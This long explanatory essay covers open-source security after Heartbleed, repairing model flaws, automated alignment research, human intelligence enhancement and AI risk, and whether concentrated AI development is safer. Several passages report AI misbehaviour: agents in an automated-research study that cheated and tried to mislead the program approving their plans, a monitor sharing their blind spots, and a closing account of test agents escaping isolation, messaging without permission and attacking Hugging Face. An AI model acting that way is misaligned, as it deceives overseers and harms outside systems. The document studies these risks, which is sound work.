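OpenSSL is a free encryption library that much of the web depends on. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a feature for checking that a connection was still open. One computer sent a short message and stated its length, and the other sent the message back. But the code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a one-letter message, claim it was 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords.

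Anyone could have read OpenSSL's code, yet the Heartbleed flaw stayed in it for two years. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, later said of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". A Google engineer and a Finnish security company found the flaw independently, at about the same time. When OpenSSL's developers announced and repaired it on 7 April 2014, up to 66% of websites were vulnerable, according to *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021). OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

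Heartbleed mainly shows that people don't necessarily read code just because they're allowed to, though it is often cited as a refutation of Linus's law. After Heartbleed made OpenSSL famous, people read its code and found more flaws. Blessing and colleagues count 33 vulnerabilities introduced in the 2012 version, or 1.8 per thousand lines added, compared with 0.8 for the previous version. They suggest that the sudden attention may explain part of the difference.

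Long delays were normal even for less famous flaws. Blessing and colleagues could date 201 vulnerabilities in three encryption libraries, and the median time from the first affected release to the repaired one was 4.2 years. The median ranged from 1.7 years for GnuTLS to 12.4 years for Mozilla's library. These are minimum figures, because nobody can date a flaw that is still undiscovered. They also don't show that closed software does better, since all three libraries were open source.

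Blessing and colleagues studied the amount and complexity of code, not the number of people who wrote it. After Heartbleed, two groups copied OpenSSL and removed the code they didn't need, which created a natural experiment. OpenSSL contained 59 vulnerabilities that nobody had yet discovered.

| Copy | Code removed | Hidden vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| LibreSSL | 22% | 25% (15 of 59) |
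| BoringSSL (Google) | 70% | 41% (24 of 59) |

If more authors write more code, the checkers also have more to read. The Google team improved security considerably by deleting code, without first having to find the flaws in it.

The same case shows why counts of known flaws can mislead. The American government's database listed only one vulnerability for BoringSSL between 2010 and 2020, compared with 153 for OpenSSL. Yet BoringSSL had inherited 35 of the 59 hidden vulnerabilities. A low count can mean that a program is safe, or that nobody looked hard or filed a report. Studies that link many contributors to many known flaws, including the one on Linux, may partly be measuring how closely people examined the code.

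Finding some of the flaws did not require a specialist. The revised *Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024) reports that only 27.5% of the vulnerabilities were mistakes in the design or implementation of the cryptography. In libraries written in C and C++, mistakes in handling memory caused or worsened 48.4% of vulnerabilities. Heartbleed was one of these, and a careful programmer with no knowledge of cryptography could have spotted it.

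### Reviewers are not authors

The studies of file authorship provide little evidence about what happens when a project adds people who only review changes. Unlike an author, a reviewer who only reads a change can't introduce a new flaw, although a bad review may give false reassurance. Supporters of wide participation could therefore accept every result about minor contributors and still want many more reviewers.

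Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, examined about 159,000 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after accounting for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had helped fix vulnerabilities before.

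The first result may only mean that developers ask more people to look at risky code. The second is more informative because it suggests the right experience matters more than the number of reviewers. If each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of noticing a flaw, ten reviewers will all miss it only 11% of the time. But if only one reviewer in fifty would recognise the flaw, there is an 82% chance that none of ten randomly chosen reviewers could find it. A large pool helps find that kind of flaw only if it includes the right specialists and they happen to look in the right place.

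Authors and reviewers also overlap. In large projects with organised reviews, between 13% and 58% of a module's minor authors count as major contributors when their reviews are included. Modules without defects after release tend to have many people who write little of the code but review a lot of it. This is some of the better evidence that more people find more flaws, though it concerns regular reviewers who know the project, not casual readers of the code.

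### Repairing a model

Finding a flaw helps only if somebody can fix it. OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed by adding a few lines of code that checked the length of the message. A language model's weights aren't lines of code that developers can correct. Developers can train the model on examples of better behaviour or filter its output, but the training may fix only the cases they thought of, or damage something else. Seger and colleagues conclude that research on a model's flaws takes more time and money than research on flaws in ordinary software, and that the fixes are often less straightforward.

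Flaws are also harder to fix once copies of a model have been distributed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Microsoft quickly fixed a closed image generator after people used it to make nude pictures of Taylor Swift. Nobody could do the same for the many downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion.

Owners of ordinary software often fail to install updates too, as Heartbleed's long aftermath showed. But the flaw usually puts the owners themselves at risk, so they have a reason to update once they hear about it. A criminal with an outdated copy of a model that helps him commit crimes wants to keep that copy, so publishing a weakness in its safeguards may help attackers more than anyone else.

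This objection doesn't apply to every flaw. A business that uses DeepSeek-R1 to write programs wants secure code, and has good reason to switch to a better version. Open weights also let outsiders fix flaws that the original developer has neglected. Outside scrutiny of an open model is therefore more useful against flaws that hurt its users than against flaws they want to exploit. People need to find that second kind before the weights are public, so the developer must give testers early access and be willing to delay the release.

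### Automated safety researchers

AI agents may soon do much of the checking and repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and power seeking. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic, Claude's developer, or in its fellowship programme.

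For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, invented a training method, applied it to the model for about half an hour, and read each other's results before trying again. Their score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved,

(new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

so a rise from 60% to 80% counted as half. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests by multiplying these shares and taking the corresponding root, which gives zero if any one test shows no improvement. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

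For every behaviour, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one test, however, the result did not generalise. This fits the worry that a fix may remove only the reported symptom.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in safety research to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the checks on general ability. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The people could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents'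 result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it looks better partly through luck.

At these prices, 37 agents would cost as much as one researcher. A small group could do a lot of checking without recruiting anyone, which weakens the case for a larger pool of people. But using agents may not improve the ratio of checking to building, because companies can use the same agents to build models faster.

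The agents also add less variety than the same number of people would. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95% did. This did not obviously hurt them, since neither runs with more varied ideas nor runs that began with a human idea scored better. But the agents knew what to look for in these tests, and variety matters more when nobody knows what is wrong.

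Agents tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the 39 was among the methods Chen and colleagues reported. The monitor that caught them ran on the same Claude model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that both would overlook.

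In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about mistakes of this kind even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much safety research depends on judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a set of tests covers the dangers that matter. Agents could make systematic errors in these judgements that neither they nor people notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and apply their results only to failures that people can already measure.

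Human outsiders are therefore likely to remain most useful where no test exists yet. CrowdStrike's researchers had to suspect that the word "Tibet" might affect a computer program before they could measure the effect. Once they had measured it, an agent could have searched for a remedy overnight.

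## Would enhancing human brains add to the danger or reduce it?

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of brain enhancement, spent seven years at MIRI looking for ways to keep AI from destroying humanity. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that he wasn't clever enough to solve the problem, and he doubts that anyone alive is. He now works on ways to produce people who might be clever enough. Some of those people could choose to build dangerous AI instead, and he has written one essay on why enhancement would lower the risk and another on why it might raise it.

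### How near are the methods?

Companies already sell a weak form of enhancement called polygenic embryo screening. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A company reads each embryo's DNA, adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic differences, and predicts traits such as height, disease risk and IQ. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. Screening can cost up to $50,000 on top of the IVF, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), and has so far led to dozens or possibly hundreds of births.

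The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is about

k × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and k is how far the best of the batch usually stands above the average. For a bell curve, k is 0.56 with two embryos, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, claimed a gain of about 7 IQ points with ten embryos and 5 with five, as Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports. Those figures imply a σ of about 4.6. With two or three viable embryos, which Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) describes as common, the same score would add only 3 or 4 points.

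A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* estimated about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. The estimates differ mainly because Nucleus claims to predict ability much better, with a score that it says accounts for about 19% of the variation between siblings. The score in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* explained 12% of the variation in general ability at age 25, or 15% when the researchers combined measurements from several ages. Such scores usually work less well within families than in the general population, as *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* points out, so 19% between siblings would be a large improvement.

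In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos. In June 2026 scientists at Columbia University reported that they had altered single letters of DNA in human embryos without the severe chromosome damage that an older method caused. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026) notes that in many embryos the change reached only some of the cells. The scientists edited genes that affect cholesterol and blood disorders. Intelligence depends on a great many genes, so raising it noticeably would take many accurate edits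 in the same embryo. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (NPR, 2026) reports that at least two American start-ups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, are doing early laboratory work on editing. American law forbids making babies from edited embryos, and Origin's chief executive says she only wants to prevent disease.

Brain implants have so far helped people with paralysis. By August 2025 seven people had received one from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, according to UnHerd (2025). The first recipient could move a cursor and play chess by thought, but 85% of the device's electrode threads later came out of place. Musk hopes for millions of implants within a decade. Controlling a cursor by thought doesn't improve a person's reasoning, however. Benson-Tilsen sees no clear way to make adults much more intelligent by any method, and expects the research to take decades.

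He places more hope in repeated selection. Scientists would turn stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. This would fit several generations of selection into a few years of laboratory work. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, includes several versions of the idea, but none is ready for use.

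Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, which about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. That is 105 IQ points above average, and even if Nucleus's claim is correct, its best case is a fifteenth of that.

### Small gains at the extremes

A modest rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of exceptionally able people. Psychologists scale IQ tests so that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 145 is three standard deviations above the average, and 0.135% of people exceed it. If everyone gained 15 points, 145 would be two standard deviations above the new average, and 2.28% of people would exceed it, about 17 times as many. The table gives the number of people per million above three scores.

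| Average gain | Above 115 | Above 145 | Above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 159,000 | 1,350 | 32 |
| 3 points | 212,000 | 2,555 | 72 |
| 7 points | 297,000 | 5,650 | 205 |
| 15 points | 500,000 | 22,750 | 1,350 |

These increases depend on everyone taking part. Exame reports that 2.8% of babies born in the United States in 2024 were conceived through IVF. If only those babies gained 7 IQ points, and their scores would otherwise have matched the general population's, the number of people in that generation with an IQ above 145 would rise by 9%, compared with more than 300% if every child gained 7 points.

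The same arithmetic applies to careful and reckless people. Suppose that one in twenty people with an IQ above 145 would build a powerful AI system recklessly if they could. Per million people, a 15-point gain would raise the number of reckless ones from 68 to 1,138 and the number of careful ones from 1,282 to 21,612. The reckless share of this group would not change, but if a single failure could cause a catastrophe, the number of reckless people matters more than their share. If careful people can prevent or contain the damage, having more of them helps.

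The number of frontier projects would probably grow much less than the number of people working on AI, because money and computing power limit how many projects can run. The additional people would matter most in research that needs few resources.

### Why Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to help

Benson-Tilsen considers strong enhancement, meaning a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points, and assumes it is open to everyone. He thinks restricting it to people of good character would be mostly impractical and ethically fraught, so he doesn't rely on this to make enhancement safe. He also assumes that AGI would kill everyone unless someone solves the alignment problem first, and that the problem is extremely hard, so he counts all research that brings AGI closer as harmful. These assumptions greatly affect the result. Someone who expects ordinary testing and training to keep AI under control will see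 less need for geniuses, and less harm in their working on AI.

*HIA and X-risk part 1*, which he published as tsvibt, makes the case for human intelligence amplification (HIA). It argues in part that making people less intelligent would not make humanity safer, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest one, so raising it would probably reduce the risk. This argument applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to detect a bias in favour of the way things are. Under the test, anyone who objects to both raising and lowering a trait should be able to explain why its current level is best.

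Benson-Tilsen admits that this isn't a proof. Someone who sees AI research as the main danger might reject his first step, since less able researchers would presumably take longer to build AGI. They would also take longer to solve alignment, so the effect on the risk is unclear. In his second essay, he also suggests that the present level of intelligence might be safer than a higher one because laws, customs and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, and a sudden change could disrupt them.

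He next argues that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, he thinks it is much easier to build an AI system that causes havoc than one that benefits humanity. Developers can also learn to build more powerful systems by trial and error, but a fatal mistake in alignment leaves no second attempt. Extra intelligence should therefore help most with tasks that people must understand before they try them.

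The bell curve gives this argument some support. Suppose that building dangerous AGI takes people with an IQ above 145, and building safe AGI takes people above 160. Raising everyone's IQ by 15 points would multiply the first group by 17 and the second by 43. But the first group would still be much larger, and it may build dangerous AGI before the second finds a safe method.

Benson-Tilsen also hopes that more capable researchers would recognise the danger sooner. Few AI researchers want to die, so those who understood that their work would kill them would stop. Researchers can currently dismiss warnings from people who know less about AI than they do, but they would find it harder to ignore many people who were plainly cleverer, better informed and almost unanimous. He accepts that clever people are good at deceiving themselves when they have a reason to, but argues that self-deception becomes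 harder as a danger becomes more concrete.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* concludes that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with good judgement about what matters. By the commenter's rough estimate, about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking this through. He suspects that such judgement needs both high intelligence and other, unknown traits, in which case more intelligence would still help people who have those traits.

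Understanding the danger might also not be enough to make researchers stop. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, firms that fully understand the danger continue because dropping out would not protect them from a rival's mistake. An enhanced researcher in that position would need a way to make everyone else stop too.

He also argues that if millions of very able people were curing diseases and inventing cheaper energy, there would be less reason to risk building AGI for the same benefits. And if enhancement were available to everyone, he argues, the majority who don't want anyone to build dangerous AI would become better at restraining the minority who do.

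### Why he fears it might do harm

In his second essay, Benson-Tilsen deliberately tries to doubt his own position. He doesn't believe all its arguments, at least as he presents them, though he says some give him real pause. He divides AI research into "red" work, which applies existing ideas in enormous training runs, and "blue" work, which looks for fundamentally new ideas. Red work needs data centres that governments can find and regulate. People can do blue work on ordinary computers and discuss it among themselves, so it is much harder to regulate or even define.

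He expects blue research to gain most from enhancement because a shortage of difficult ideas holds it back more than a shortage of money or labour. Suppose enhancement doubles the speed at which people find ideas and changes nothing else. If finding ideas takes up 90% of the time in a field, the field moves 1.8 times as fast. If it takes up 10%, as it might in passing a law, the work goes only 5% faster.

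This is also why regulation might fall behind. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it to millions of people takes a lot of work. Politicians need time to understand it and negotiate, and most of them would be adults who had not benefited from enhancement. Benson-Tilsen worries that researchers could become able to evade any rule, much as people have evaded rules against tax evasion and film piracy.

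Safety research needs difficult ideas too, but he argues that it is harder to divide among many people. Someone trying to make AI more capable can run an experiment, see whether the result is better, and combine a new training method with other people's designs. Alignment researchers more often make progress by learning why a whole class of solutions will fail. He compares this to the P versus NP problem, a famous open question in computer science. Mathematicians have shown that certain kinds of proof can't settle it, and a newcomer who doesn't know this will probably waste time on one of them. A thousand fairly clever people could therefore speed up AI development considerably while repeating each other's mistakes in alignment, which would benefit more from a few extraordinary people.

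Chen, Wen and Kirchner's results with automated researchers are evidence against part of this argument. The automated researchers worked on alignment problems in parallel and improved models' scores on unseen tests. But people had already defined and measured those problems, whereas Benson-Tilsen is concerned with problems that nobody knows how to state yet.

Enhancement might not help even if it sped up AGI research and alignment research equally. Suppose AGI is 40 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive in 20 years and the solution in 30. The solution would still come too late, and the disaster would happen sooner.

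His broadest worry is that ability may grow faster than wisdom. Researchers can measure IQ fairly easily, so they are likely to focus on raising it and neglect patience, humility and good judgement. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. The result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control.

The first people to use enhancement might also be unusually willing to break rules or take risks. If they formed a close community, they could share mistaken beliefs about AI and fail to correct each other, much as projects that copy one method share the same flaws.

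Benson-Tilsen answers many of these objections by treating them as further problems for clever people to solve. For example, if society directs its most capable people into dangerous research, somebody needs to work out how to change that. This answer is less convincing for problems that depend mainly on time. A country can't give enhanced children good institutions to grow up in if it needs those children, as adults, to design the institutions.

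### Would enhancement arrive too late?

Genetically enhanced children couldn't do research until they grew up. Benson-Tilsen told a commenter that with perhaps $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could plausibly develop strong genetic enhancement within 5 or 10 years. If the children needed another 20 years to become researchers, they would start in 25 to 30 years. The commenter, who expects AGI in 5 to 20 years, guessed that enhancement would take about 50 years.

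Suppose AGI has the same chance h of arriving in each year until it does. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is (1 − h)^t. If enhanced researchers started work after 30 years, they would have a 21% chance of starting before AGI arrives if h is 5%, and a 4% chance if h is 10%.

Benson-Tilsen replies that even a small chance is worth a lot when everyone's life is at stake. If enhancement could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, it would prevent the disasters in the ten years between. If h is the yearly chance of disaster, the chance of survival rises by (1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50, which is about 5 percentage points if h is 5% and 1 point if h is 10%. He has also begun encouraging others to enter the field, and *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (TsviBT, 2026) invites scientists with relevant projects to get in touch about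 funding.

His calculation leaves out the harm that enhanced researchers might do. Suppose that h is 5% and the first of them start work after 30 years. If they bring AGI closer and so raise h to 9.75% for the next ten years, the chance of reaching year 40 safely is the same as the chance of reaching year 50 without them. They could therefore almost double the yearly danger before they cancelled out the benefit, but only if they made the world safe by year 40; otherwise they would add danger and bring no benefit.

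The delay weakens the case against enhancement as much as the case for it. If AGI arrives in ten years, no genetically enhanced person will have helped build it or stop it. Only indirect effects could matter that soon. Benson-Tilsen hopes that a credible plan for making people more able would weaken the case for AGI, but he also considers the possibility that AI developers would hurry for fear of being replaced by enhanced people.

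### People who want to do harm

The discussion so far has assumed that the people who build dangerous AI mean well or are careless. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu consider the few people who want to kill on a vast scale. They argue that scientific progress makes biological and nuclear weapons easier to produce, and that cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. Even if almost everyone used their extra ability well, a very small group might then be able to cause a catastrophe.

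Persson and Savulescu agree with Benson-Tilsen that it is easier to do harm than good, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Benson-Tilsen reasons that people who want to do good need the extra intelligence more, while Persson and Savulescu reason that a few harmful people can outweigh everybody else. Who is right depends partly on how much ability the harm requires. If building a weapon takes an IQ above 115 and inventing a defence takes an IQ above 145, a 15-point gain roughly triples the number of people able to build the weapon and increases the number able to invent the defence 17-fold. But the extra inventors help only if a defence is possible and arrives in time.

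Persson and Savulescu say the danger is a reason against cognitive enhancement, but they also see reasons in its favour and don't conclude that it is wrong on balance. They say research on it should go together with research on moral enhancement, by which they mean making people more altruistic and just. They think biological moral enhancement is possible in principle but probably distant. If a safe method existed, they think there would be strong reasons to make it compulsory, because the people who most needed it would be least likely to volunteer.

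Recent genetic evidence also suggests that moral enhancement would lag behind cognitive enhancement. The DNA score that explained 12% to 15% of the variation in ability explained at most 2% of the variation in behaviour problems. A purpose-built score might do better, since this one was designed to predict ability, and behaviour problems are not the same as malice. But parents who choose embryos today have much better information about a child's likely test scores than about its character.

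Elizabeth Fenton replied in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010) that Persson and Savulescu overstate the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalue its benefits. The remedy they want, moral enhancement, depends on scientific progress, so holding back cognitive enhancement could delay it. More able scientists might also find ways to survive existing threats. John Harris argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that better reasoning is one of the main ways people become morally better, and that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away a valuable freedom. Persson and Savulescu answered that morally enhanced people would be as free as those who already refuse to do wrong because they see good reasons against it.

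Harris's first point is most convincing about harm that people do through prejudice or ignorance. It is less convincing about people who understand the suffering of others well and don't care, because making them cleverer would probably just make them more effective at causing harm.

### Malevolent builders and indifferent machines

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann examine such people in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020). They use "malevolent" for people with strong narcissistic, psychopathic, sadistic or Machiavellian traits, and point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao as leaders who showed some of these traits and caused immense suffering. They worry more about people with enough self-control to hide their intentions and rise to power than about impulsive criminals, who often end up in prison.

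Advanced technology could make a malevolent person's power greater and more lasting. Past tyrants needed soldiers and officials who might disobey, but a tyrant with obedient AI systems would need far fewer. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests of malevolence that are hard to cheat, to help choose who will hold great power. They also suggest that anyone who uses genetic enhancement to produce highly intelligent people should consider selecting against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies. They urge great caution with both ideas, since a government could misuse a test of character to exclude its opponents.

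A malevolent developer is a different danger from a "psychopathic" AI system. A malevolent developer may build a system that harms people by doing exactly what it was built to do, which in Bostrom's terms is a failure to solve the political problem. A well-meaning developer may build a system that understands people but gives their interests no weight, perhaps because the training rewarded something slightly different from what the developer wanted. Screening the staff for psychopathy would not have prevented this second failure, which is one of control.

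Enhancement would affect the danger of losing control of a system differently from the danger of someone using it to do harm. A more able developer who means well should make fewer mistakes in controlling the system, so long as the developer's ambition doesn't grow even faster. A more able malevolent developer would also make fewer such mistakes, which would make the system more useful for doing harm. Better alignment methods would therefore reduce the first danger and might increase the second. Both can occur together if a malevolent developer loses control of a system that was already dangerous.

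### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would fall somewhere between enhancing people and building AI. Scientists would scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer, which nobody can do yet. If it became possible, the owner of the computers could run many copies of one able person, faster than a biological brain works, so emulation could increase both the number of researchers and their ability. The copies would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, and might make the same mistakes. Copies of a malevolent person would also begin malevolent.

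In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg tentatively conclude that brain emulation would be safer if it arrived early, while computers are still slow, because the first copies would be few and expensive to run, and society would have more time to adjust. Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, considers emulation very dangerous and expects it to take longer than genetic enhancement.

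Eckersley and Sandberg also consider whether scientists should develop emulation openly, which they think depends on computer security. Open research appears safer if owners can protect their computers, but if attackers can easily steal computing power, publishing the methods would help them run copies of their own. Eckersley and Sandberg think the arguments slightly favour the more secure future, so they tentatively recommend open research and open-source software.

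## Is a small expert group safer?

Leaving the most capable systems to a few experienced developers, or even to one, would give a few people great power, and some of the most experienced laboratories had serious accidents in 2026. The case for doing so is that each extra project may add a risk of failure, and that people often don't read the code they are free to inspect.

### The case for concentration

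A single project takes the risk only once, and most race models predict that developers with fewer rivals take more care. A developer without close rivals is also freer to stop. *An international project to develop AGI*, from the research group Forethought, argues that even a short-term monopoly would let the developer slow down during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI research. Being able to pause for a few months at a time could then be very valuable.

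Security should be easier too, because a spy has fewer places to steal the weights from. Since safety researchers are scarce, having fewer projects could also give each one a larger safety team. If about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, as Stephen McAleese estimated, three projects could employ 200 each, while thirty could employ only 20 each. People who stay with one project also learn how its systems tend to fail.

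Supporters disagree about who should run such a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers one directly controlled by the US government. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, prefers a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which many countries and companies would pool their resources for civilian purposes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) models its project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would make everyday decisions, and its partners would have real influence over a few important ones.

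### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that replacing several competing Western projects with one would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project may still compete, and governments could use regulation to limit racing between separate projects. Competition can also encourage safety, because companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

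The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's computing power might lengthen its lead over China and leave more time to stop. But China might centralise in response, and a large, bureaucratic project might produce fewer new ideas. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China could also find it politically hard to pause. In September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was already saying that the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

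A single project would have fewer systems to secure and would probably get more help from the government. It would also be a more tempting target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If the attacker had a 33% chance against each of three projects, the chance of at least one theft would be 70%. The three would be as safe as the single project only if the chance against each fell to about 21%. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could provide or require strong security at several companies, though they say they are not experts on the subject.

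Critics of a single project worry most that it would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to use weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. People inside it could more easily build in "secret loyalties", which would make the AI covertly serve them, because fewer outsiders would know enough to notice. At worst, a small group could use the systems to seize permanent control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it.

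A single project could have safeguards, such as letting many companies fine-tune its models and compete to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt these would last. A company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly that shares access only because of a rule could ignore the rule once it became powerful enough.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising Western AI development in a single project is "probably net bad", but they are very unsure. They could be wrong if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, if only a single project could be made secure, or if China didn't speed up in response to centralisation. Their judgement also depends on their estimate that a disaster from misalignment is less than 10% likely. Someone who thinks it much more likely has more reason to accept the political dangers of a monopoly. They also think that designing either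 arrangement well matters more than which one the West chooses.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can divide the revenue and both cover their costs. They are replying to people who think the debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one project. To keep a leader from getting too far ahead, governments could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one.

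### More projects, more gambles

Their comparison provides little evidence about how likely each project is to build a misaligned system by mistake. If such a system could do irreparable harm, an aligned one that someone else built three months earlier might not help much. On this view, developers should make as few attempts as possible and inspect each result closely. If the first system is aligned, they should use it for alignment research before anyone tries again.

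Extra projects may also produce a success that changes what other laboratories do. If one laboratory proved that ordinary training makes models scheme against their developers, its rivals would have strong reasons to look for the same problem. If it found a safe method that also made money, they could no longer claim that safety was impractical. But the laboratory might have to give away valuable secrets, and perhaps only a few hundred people could tell whether its method worked. A success is more likely to spread in time if it comes while systems are too weak for a single failure to be catastrophic. Once systems are superhuman, the first failure may happen before other laboratories have learned from the success.

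It may be possible to limit the number of gambles without creating a monopoly. One of Hadshar and Davidson's suggestions is to require a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. One authority would then decide whether to go ahead, but several companies would still own the systems. This would reduce the number of gambles only if the authority was willing to refuse.

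### Arguments against leaving AI to a few

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard argues against licensing the development of powerful models. Under licensing, a few companies would have the full models while everyone else used a restricted service. He thinks this imbalance would be unsustainable if AI became very powerful, because anyone who wanted power or money would try to steal a model, build one, or take over an organisation that had one. He would rather regulate risky uses and let people with many kinds of expertise look for threats and defend against them.

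In 2023, Howard estimated that joining the frontier cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, says a new frontier model now costs billions. High costs have therefore concentrated frontier development in fewer companies, without the licences Howard feared.

Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that many people who lead AI companies are thoughtful, but says that "good intentions are not a governance system". His example is a policy under which Anthropic could quietly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski mainly objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He wants a "research commons" with enough computing power for independent scientists to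 work at the frontier. This would let more people check the companies' work, but it would also add another group building frontier systems.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak is more open to restrictions, provided they are narrow and address measurable risks. Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, worries about a government that replaces its officials with AI systems. Officials ordered to persecute political opponents can resign or tell the press, but obedient AI systems wouldn't. Barak doesn't think training models to refuse such orders, as some developers hope to do, will work, because a model in a secret government facility would have too little information about its situation to recognise a seizure of power. He also doesn't want AI systems to decide for themselves when to leak secrets. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists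 and ordinary citizens their own strong AI systems to monitor the government.

These arguments mostly concern what Bostrom called the political problem, and someone who fears losing control of AI altogether may think they miss the main danger. But Barak also addresses control, arguing that failures in closed settings are riskier because they are more likely to go unnoticed than failures in front of millions of users and independent researchers.

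Parth Asawa and Gonzalez argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that the frontier laboratories know most about the dangers but also stand to gain from rules that keep competitors out. Governments can't easily tell good advice from self-interest when almost everyone with the necessary knowledge works for the companies. They propose well-funded public-interest institutions that would study frontier systems without publishing everything they learned. They compare this to medicine, where a company develops a drug but doesn't decide alone whether it is safe to sell.

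### Accidents at the leading laboratories

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than in its public products. Agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, and into part of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that took part in an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

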